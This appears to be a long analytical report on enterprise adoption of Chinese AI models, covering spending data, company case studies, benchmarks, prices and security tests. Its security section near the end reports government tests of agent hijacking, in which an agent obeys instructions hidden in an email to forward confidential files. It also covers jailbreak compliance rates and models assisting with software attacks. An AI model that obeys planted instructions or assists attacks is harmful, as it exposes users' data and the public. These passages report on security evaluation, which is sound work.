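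Actual AI spending is even more uneven than in the example. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports median July spending of $7,400 per employee among the top 1% of American businesses and about $650 among the top 10%. The typical company spent about $12 per employee. Among 1,000 companies of equal size with these levels of spending, the ten biggest spenders would account for roughly half of the total, or about 5% each. If token use is proportional to spending, one of these ten could raise the Chinese share of tokens by about five percentage points by moving all its work from Claude to DeepSeek. The number of companies with a Chinese model would rise by one, or not at all if that company had already been testing DeepSeek.

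### Records that bear on a count of enterprises

Rising token share, downloads or derivatives are consistent with Gartner's forecast but can't confirm it, because none of these records identifies the companies behind the activity. They are better evidence of supply. A company that wants a Chinese model in late 2026 can find many versions, tools that support them and programmers who have used them, which was much less true in 2024.

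Amazon, Microsoft and Google could come much closer to an answer because they know which models their business customers use, but none of them appears to publish the shares. Some companies also run their own gateways behind their firewalls to pass employees' requests to approved models. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, distinguishes these from token marketplaces such as OpenRouter and from public gateways such as Vercel's. Records from the private gateways would be the best evidence about large companies, but none are public. Vercel publishes shares, but they don't separate Chinese models from other open-weight ones or count customers.

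More data may come from Moonshot, which is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of the revenue from hosting Kimi K3. Nolan writes that the open questions include how to audit token counts. A developer that receives a share of revenue needs reliable counts of use and would have a commercial reason to publish counts that show heavy use.

The only public records that currently count companies are Ramp's payment data and Harmonic Security's network monitoring. Harmonic's measure is too loose for Gartner's forecast because it counts a company even if it has only one user. Ramp's is closer to measuring a deliberate decision by the company, and only Ramp's has a monthly trend.

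That trend is too slow to meet Gartner's forecast. Between January and July 2026, the odds that an AI-spending business in Ramp's data paid a model-serving platform grew 1.4-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, while the forecast requires roughly 4.4-fold a year. At the observed pace, the share would reach only about 14% by the end of 2027. Hidden use could make the true share higher, but for half of these businesses to have a Chinese model by then at the same growth rate, about 29% would have needed one already in July 2026, nearly five times the share Ramp counted.

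## Companies that build on Chinese models

When payment records and network logs don't show which model a company uses, the company itself is often the only source. Some companies name their models to promote a product, and others have done so because Congress asked. In April 2026, two US House committees opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) describes that use as a national security risk.

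These cases show that companies adopt Chinese models and how they do it, but not how common it is. A manufacturer that sorts invoices with Qwen has no reason to announce it, and neither does one that looked at Qwen and decided against it. The committees also wrote to companies they already had reason to think used Chinese models, so the fact that all three did is weak evidence that adoption is common.

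| Organisation | Chinese model and task | Route | Stage | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, holiday rentals | Qwen, for customer service | Open weights on US servers | In production | Airbnb, including to Congress |
| DoorDash, food delivery | 25 model families, various uses | Not published | In use | DoorDash, to Congress |
| Cursor, programming tool | Kimi K2.5, for writing code | Derivative model | In production, under review | Cursor, after others found out |
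| Thomson Reuters, legal software and news | Qwen3.5, for document review | Derivative model | First product announced | The company |
| Harvey, legal software | Kimi K3, for legal work | Derivative model | Research preview | The company |
| Coinbase, cryptocurrency exchange | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, for programmers | Internal gateway, host not published | Experiment | Its chief executive |
| Lindy, AI start-up | DeepSeek V4, for all traffic | Not published | In production | The company |
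| WPIC, online retail services | Qwen and Kimi, for analytics and logistics | Self-hosting | In production | Its chief executive |
| AI Singapore, national research programme | Qwen3, for South-East Asian languages | Derivative model | Released | The programme |

### Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in an October 2025 interview that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap (Lung, 2025, *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*). Qwen was one of 13 models behind the company's customer service agent, along with models from OpenAI and Google. Airbnb said a new version of the agent had reduced the number of users who needed a human by 15%, but that reduction came from the whole system, not Qwen alone.

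Chesky sounded more cautious after the House inquiry began. In May 2026, he said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba, gave no data to Chinese companies, and mainly used "a variety of open-source models", some of them American (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). Airbnb has told CNBC that its use of Chinese models is "limited".

The committees published their findings on 20 November 2026. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The servers' location supports Chesky's point about data. But 80,000 conversations a day is about 29 million a year,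 so Airbnb's use of Qwen can only be called "limited" if the company was comparing it with everything else it does with AI.

DoorDash told the committees that it had 25 Chinese model families in real use, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash could switch most of the others almost immediately. Gartner's count would include DoorDash as one enterprise, regardless of how many Chinese models it used. The case also supports the idea that a large company with many teams is very likely to end up using a Chinese model somewhere, though DoorDash's policy evidently allowed such models.

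The committees want companies to use American models, but they accept that companies have ordinary business reasons for building on Chinese ones. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), from the House Committee on Homeland Security, quotes their letter to DoorDash, which lists competitive capabilities, lower costs, more customisation and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers. Gartner's analyst gives much the same reasons.

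### How Thomson Reuters turned Qwen into Thomson

Thomson Reuters, the Toronto company that owns the Reuters news agency and the legal database Westlaw, has published the most detailed account of building on a Chinese model. In the technical report *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), its researchers and their partners say they wanted a model that the company could control, but judged that training one from scratch would waste money. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and reason, and made a smaller version from Qwen3.6-35B.

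A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London first set out to change Qwen's values. Silverman's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* explains that the team looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompanied unwanted behaviour, and adjusted the weights to weaken them. The team then trained the model to prefer answers that followed a public set of ethical principles. The resulting model, Snowdon, scored 85.3% on Thomson Reuters' test of political neutrality, compared with 51.5% for the original Qwen. But its robustness score fell from 66.7% to 42.2%, and later training recovered only part of the loss.

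Next, the researchers trained the model on legal, tax and news texts, then on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, they used reinforcement learning, giving the model research tasks and search tools and rewarding good answers and accurate citations. Training a model on a speciality can make it lose other skills, so the researchers tested its general abilities throughout. According to Silverman, one of the most successful remedies was to blend the newly trained model's weights with the original's.

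Chen and colleagues put the cost of the chips for the final three-week training run at under $450,000. That is about 1% of the project's total cost of about $40 million, which includes staff, experts, suppliers and earlier experiments. The technical team had at most 36 people and used up to 368 Nvidia B200 chips at a time. Building the two models took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5, but the $40 million covers two years of work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026).

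| Thomson Reuters' own tests, scores in % | Qwen3.5 (the base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2, unmodified | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 82.8 |

Thomson scored 5.5 points higher than its base model and came close to one of Anthropic's best models of the time. Without any of this work, GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model that anyone could download, scored only 1.3 points below Thomson. A company that mainly wanted a better average score could therefore have got most of the gain by waiting a few months. Thomson Reuters also wanted to own its model and have it work well with the company's databases. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, told SiliconANGLE that better open models would give later versions of Thomson a stronger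 foundation.

In a blind comparison covering more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to each of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Thomson had access to the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems had the web. SiliconANGLE reports that Thomson was broadly competitive with the leaders when all the models had only the web.

Thomson Reuters (2026) announced the model, Thomson, on 24 August. It was first used in Tabular Analysis, a feature of the company's AI assistant for lawyers, CoCounsel Legal, that can extract answers from up to 10,000 documents. Thomson is the default model there, but a customer's administrator can select another. According to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*, Hron told Business Insider that CoCounsel as a whole still relied mostly on Claude. The company had spent $40 million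 and added a model derived from a Chinese one, but it kept its American supplier.

### What the buyers of such products know

The press release for Thomson mentions "a strong open-source foundation" but not Qwen. Hron named Qwen in the interview, as does the technical report, so a careful buyer could find out. But a law firm that read only the press release would not know that its document review ran on a model derived from a Chinese one. More than one million professionals use CoCounsel, according to Thomson Reuters' *Why we built Thomson*, though many of them may never use the feature that runs on Thomson.

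Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without telling customers that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz writes that the release reached more than one million daily users and that a developer discovered the Kimi base within hours. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot's own employees, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. In all three accounts, the discovery came from outside Cursor, which then confirmed it.

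Cursor responded that it had done most of the work itself. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. In May, Cursor released a successor, Composer 2.5, built on the same base. *Model Drop* (Handy AI, 2026) puts Cursor's own share of that model at 85%. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that after a few generations of retraining, it matters little which open model a developer started from. If Gartner agreed, its count would exclude some enterprises whose software still descended from a Chinese model.

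Harvey, an American company that sells AI software to law firms, said from the start that its Tenet model was based on Kimi K3. It presented Tenet in August 2026, after training Kimi K3 further on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, using roughly 150 Nvidia chips for two months. Harvey chose a Chinese model even though OpenAI is one of its investors. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reported a launch, but Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and says the move into production is still to come.

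Harvey's results explain both the interest and the delay. Its benchmark counts a task as complete only if the work meets every item on an expert's checklist, which averages 50 items. Tenet completed almost twice as many tasks as the unmodified Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, but still fell short on roughly four tasks in five. Cost is the stronger argument for building on Chinese models. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* quotes an earlier Harvey experiment in which a retrained Kimi K2.6 completed 15% of 100 tasks for $84, while Anthropic's Opus completed 14% for $954.

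A company that builds on open weights may still need a separate agreement with the Chinese developer. The Next Web reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires one from businesses that offer models as a service and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue. Harvey's revenue is far above that, but it isn't clear whether its software counts as such a service.

### Trials that sound like adoption

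Some news reports overstated Coinbase's experiment with Chinese models. In July 2026 its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that the company was "experimenting with defaulting to" GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 for its engineers, according to Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low*. The engineers could still choose other models. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reported that he had moved his company to Chinese models, and China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026) reported that Coinbase had adopted them as default tools.

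Coinbase cut its AI costs by nearly half, but China Daily attributes this to switching models, sending each request to a suitable model, and caching (reusing earlier work instead of paying for it again). It is unknown how much of the saving came from the Chinese models. Coinbase would still count towards Gartner's forecast if trials are included.

Lindy, a start-up, switched entirely from Claude to DeepSeek in June. It said that the switch saved millions of dollars and improved performance on many tasks. Its bill for models had exceeded its payroll. Few large enterprises spend that much on models relative to payroll, so most have much less reason to risk replacing a supplier outright.

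Larger and older companies seem to be moving more slowly. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reports that SmartBear, a software company, was still testing where open-weight models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 would make financial sense. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that such models were among the top three topics his clients discussed, but that he didn't see them in use "at scale". Kulp found that open-weight models were far from the norm in enterprises, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

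Some reports describe an individual's use of a model rather than a company's. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched to Kimi K3 for many of his daily tasks within days of its release. One executive's preference would make Mozilla an adopter only under the loosest definition.

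### Cloud catalogues and users outside the United States

Large cloud services make trials like these easy. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure catalogue in January 2025, days after the model came out. Amazon began offering R1 as a managed model on its Bedrock service that March and added Alibaba's Qwen3 in September. Google's Vertex AI also added models from both developers that year. Once a cloud service lists a model, thousands of enterprises that already have a contract with the service can use it, but the listing doesn't show how many do.

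A company that does business in China may have its own reason to use a Chinese model. WPIC, which runs online shops, warehouses and marketing in Asia for consumer brands, employs several hundred people in China. Its chief executive, Jacob Cooke, writes in an opinion piece for Yicai Global that the firm downloaded Qwen and Kimi, trained them on 15 years of its Chinese sales data, and runs them on its own servers. He reports "significant" gains in efficiency but gives no figures. Unnamed sources told China Daily in August that Tesla was testing Qwen for its cars in China. A multinational could thus count toward Gartner's forecast because one subsidiary uses a Chinese model.

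Elsewhere, public institutions have also adapted Chinese models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, had based its models for South-East Asian languages on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, but in November 2025 it released one based on Qwen3. In Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built its reasoning model K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Qwen2.5. Companies in both regions can use these models, but the releases don't show how many do.

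Using Chinese models can be politically awkward. Constantin reports that the AI company Sarvam has faced a backlash in India for reselling DeepSeek's models after winning support to build a national model.

### Refusals and exits

Companies rarely announce when they reject a supplier, so the public record contains far fewer refusals than adoptions. Microsoft is an exception: its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app because of concerns about propaganda and data stored in China. Microsoft was already selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model from its own data centres.

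Cursor may become the best-known company to stop using Chinese models. Its developer, Anysphere, told the House committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) adds that it has set no timetable and named no replacement. Cursor might have stopped using Kimi even without the inquiry. Before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* had reported that Cursor was training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware.

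If Cursor replaces Kimi, every customer whose only Chinese model came with Cursor will stop having one, probably without making any decision.

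## Tests of capability, price and security

Gartner's analyst expects companies to add Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and open, which assumes the models are good enough to use. In tests from mid-2026, the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Some Chinese models are still extremely cheap, but the most capable now cost as much per token as some American rivals. Security is the main technical objection. Some risks come with a model's weights, and others arise only when a company sends data to the developer's servers.

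### How the best models compare

Moonshot introduced its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests into one score. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) writes that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the best closed ones. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index, and Kimi's score fell to 46.

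| Model | Developer's country | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 55 | 46 |

The drop came from a change of tests. Artificial Analysis removed three, including a test of office work on which Kimi had come third among all models. It added a test of scientific research tasks and a coding test graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes, each worth 15% of the total. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reproduces Moonshot's own comparison, in which Kimi scored 38% on an earlier version of the science test and Opus scored 63%. At a weight of 15%, a deficit of that size would account for about four of the 12 index points between the two models.

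The new index is probably the better measure of general ability, because 60% of it uses private questions or answers. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its scores without making it more useful. But science makes up a quarter of the index, and few companies need a model to do physics. Kimi beat Opus by 73% to 70% on a test of workflows in business software, and by 31% to 26% on one of reasoning about professional documents, but these tests together make up only 10% of the index. A company that wants a model to process invoices could reasonably prefer Kimi despite its lower overall score.

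The measured gap between China and the US depends just as much on the choice of tests. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 5% behind Opus 5.5 on the old Artificial Analysis index and 21% behind on the new one.

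The gap has widened since then. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, 19 points above Kimi's score on the new index. Few companies would want to pay for Fable at its highest setting, though, given its cost per task.

A model's hallucination rate alone can give a misleading picture of its reliability. The rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate rose from 39% in Kimi K2.6 to 51% in Kimi K3, the previous version. But Kimi K3 also answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33%, so its wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 28% of all questions. Companies still have good reason to have someone check the results, since the model answered more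 than one in four of these hard questions wrongly.

### Open-weight rivals from outside China

Chinese models lead among open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest of these on the new index, though Moonshot had only promised to release its weights by 4 November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led among models whose weights were already public.

Companies that want open weights can also choose models from outside China. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October.

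These models matter for Gartner's forecast even if they are somewhat weaker. Employees who wanted a Chinese model could previously tell a distrustful security department that no other open-weight model was good enough. That is becoming harder to argue for routine work, and an Amazon customer can choose Ergo without a political debate. Both releases came after Gartner made the forecast.

### The gap in months

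A lag in months is easier to interpret than index points. The most detailed estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method also used in many school exams. The method assigns each task a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has a 91% chance. To estimate the lag, CAISI finds an earlier American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one and compares their release dates.

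| Tester | Chinese model | Ability | Lag behind American or closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

The first row is from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the next two follow from release dates in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The British institute's estimate is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also reports a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The American and British governments both have reasons to watch Chinese AI closely, but their estimates are close to that of Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), an independent commentator.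 In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, he thinks there is a case for a lag of four to seven months, if one ignores the model's missing features and its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks.

CAISI's individual scores show where GLM-5.2 was behind.

| Test, scores in % | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
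| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

On the public tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by no more than six points. It trailed by 36 on PortBench, which no developer can have seen and which requires a model to rewrite a program in another language. The gap may be smaller on the public tests because developers train their models on material too similar to them, or because several of the tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, as the mathematics scores suggest. Z.ai says that GLM-5.2's coding ability lies between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

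Other estimates of the lag cover a wider range. A manager at Alibaba's cloud division said in June that China was only "100 days behind" (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). Alibaba makes Qwen, so it has an interest in a low figure. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese AI as a serious threat and puts the lag at three to 12 months, according to a Chinese summary on the news site Huxiu.

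Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag may grow to nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the researchers are right, Chinese developers have kept up partly by learning from models that American companies could make harder to copy.

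A lag of six or even nine months is not a serious obstacle for most companies. If the best American model could do a task well in December 2025, such as summarising a complaint, a free Chinese model could probably do it well by the following summer. A company whose engineers rely on agents for difficult programming would notice the difference more, because CAISI's private test found the largest gap in coding. But an enterprise counts towards the forecast if it finds just one use for a Chinese model, and the models are good enough for that.

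### Prices and a monthly bill

Developers charge separately for input tokens, which a customer sends, and output tokens, which the model produces. Output tokens usually cost several times more. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison points out that this is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version.

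Suppose a company's customer service software sends 100,000 requests a month. Each contains 4,000 tokens of instructions and correspondence, and each answer is 500 tokens long. The company then pays for 400 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $1,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $1,300 |
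| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $2,600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $5,200 |

Kimi costs the company half as much as Opus but no less than GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 55 on the new Artificial Analysis index to Kimi's 46. Moonshot has raised its prices since the spring. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and Kimi K3 cost $15 at its July release. Even after October's cut, output costs two and a half times as much as it did with K2.6. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, still charge less than Moonshot.

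### Cost per completed task

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task, because it may use more tokens to reach the same answer, or fail and have to try again. If a company repeats each failed request until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of a completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens on the old index, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. If Kimi used 50% more input and output tokens than Opus 5.5 on the customer service work, its bill would rise from $1,300 to $1,950, or 75% of the Opus bill. Kimi would then be cheaper per completed task only if its success rate were more than 75% of Opus's.

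| 100,000 tasks a month | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens, no failures | $1,300 | $2,600 |
| Kimi uses 50% more tokens, no failures | $1,950 | $2,600 |
| The same, with success rates of 73% and 70% | $2,670 | $3,710 |
| The same, with success rates of 38% and 63% | $5,120 | $4,110 |

The success rates in the last two rows come from the tests of business software and scientific research. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, because customer service is easier than either and a model that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. They show how the cheaper model can end up costing more when the work is hard for it.

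Staff time can cost more than either model. If an employee on $30 an hour takes one minute to check an answer, the check costs 50 cents, compared with 2.6 cents for the answer itself from Opus and 1.3 cents from Kimi in this example. Switching to Kimi would therefore make little difference to the total costs of a company that checks every answer. The saving would matter much more to a company that checks few answers or runs millions of requests.

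AI agents change the price comparison again, because they send the same text back to the model at every step. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and produced 275 million output tokens, so output was less than 1% of the total. Developers discount repeated input. Moonshot charges 20 cents per million tokens for it. Anthropic charges about 16 cents for Fable after a 98% discount, plus an extra charge for storing the text. The most expensive American model in the comparison may therefore cost no more than Kimi for the repeated input in an agent's work.

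Fable cost $26.54 per task at its highest setting. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task, but that figure comes from the old index, which used different tasks, so the two can't be compared directly. The best measurements on the same tasks are from July 2026, when Artificial Analysis compared the models then on the market. Artificial Analysis (2026) added several American models that had just come out.

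| Model | Developer's country | Index score, July | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 | United States | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | United States | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | United States | 51 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 44 | $0.04 |

GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level a week earlier. Then OpenAI and Meta both undercut it, and Grok 4.5 offered a higher score for about the same price. Only DeepSeek was much cheaper than the rest, at about a fifth of the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, with a score seven points lower. A company with a large volume of simple work therefore has a strong reason to use DeepSeek alongside a more capable American model. Gartner's advice on costs would lead companies to this combination.

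Slow answers are another drawback. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 took 56 minutes on average to finish a long office task, about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5. It used 83 rounds of calls to the model and 120,000 output tokens. A company can lower the reasoning effort of some models, but then it may not get the published performance. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists three levels of effort and recommends the highest, which is the default, for reproducing its test results.

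### IDC's claim about Chinese prices

In the spring of 2026, IDC claimed that the leading Chinese models cost between a tenth and a sixth as much per token as foreign competitors "such as Gemini". It did not list the models or describe its method. The claim appeared in an article that urged Chinese companies to set up token budgets.

By late 2026 the claim no longer held for the most capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2, half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. In July, GLM-5.2 cost about a third as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and more than GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost a twenty-sixth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, far below IDC's range, but it was also a much weaker model. The Huxiu summary of *Red Lines* also gives a price difference of up to 17 times on OpenRouter, but that figure is for the most extreme pair of models.

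Price differences are smaller between models of similar ability. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that competed best with it on cost. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's, according to Digital Watch. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimates that GLM-5.2 has similar abilities to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. CAISI's results make it doubtful that the models' abilities are similar in difficult programming.

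IDC attributes the low prices partly to cheap renewable electricity in western China, where power costs data centres a third to a fifth of what it does in Europe and America. This can't explain a low price when an American cloud provider runs the model, because the provider pays American electricity prices.

It can't lower the cost of self-hosting outside China either. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a company needs at least six. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs at least 20. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 20 chips cost about $44,000 a month, whereas the customer service work in the example would cost $1,950 through Moonshot's API at Kimi K3's launch price. The company would need more than two million such requests a month for self-hosting to save money, if 20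 chips could handle that many. Most companies that host a model this large must have reasons other than cost, the obvious one being control over data.

### Government tests of security

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 models. It tested them on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, and concluded that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

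Agent hijacking is a direct danger to an ordinary company. For example, an employee could ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, and the agent could obey hidden instructions in one of them to forward confidential files. Compliance with malicious requests is mainly a danger to the public. A company's own staff are unlikely to ask for help with an attack, so the company faces little risk from a model that would provide it, except perhaps to its reputation.

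Newer Chinese models are much harder to hijack. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendars and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious goals, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to create new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. A company that gives an agent access to its email would still be safer with one of the closed American models, though the difference is far smaller than in 2025.

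GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused to develop attacks on software step by step when the prompt did not mention a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting similar attacks. Kimi K3 was also better at these tasks than GLM-5.2.

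Z.ai presents its models as useful for defence. When it released GLM-5.3 in August, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Some evidence supports this claim. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards of leading American models had blocked its requests. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI found it clearly weaker at building attacks, where it scored 21% on the main test and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. However, a company defending its own systems mostly needs the skills that Graphistry and Semgrep tested.

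### Limits of the American tests

CAISI belongs to a government that wants companies to use American models, so its methods deserve attention. For the capability tests, it switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. The versions on sale keep those safeguards and may refuse some cybersecurity work, so the scores exaggerate the advantage a paying customer would get on such tasks. CAISI kept the safeguards on when it tested security.

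CAISI's choice of comparison models also affects its results on cost. In 2025 it found DeepSeek less competitive on cost, and in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on most tests. Both findings could be correct for the models compared, but neither shows that Chinese models in general are cheap or expensive.

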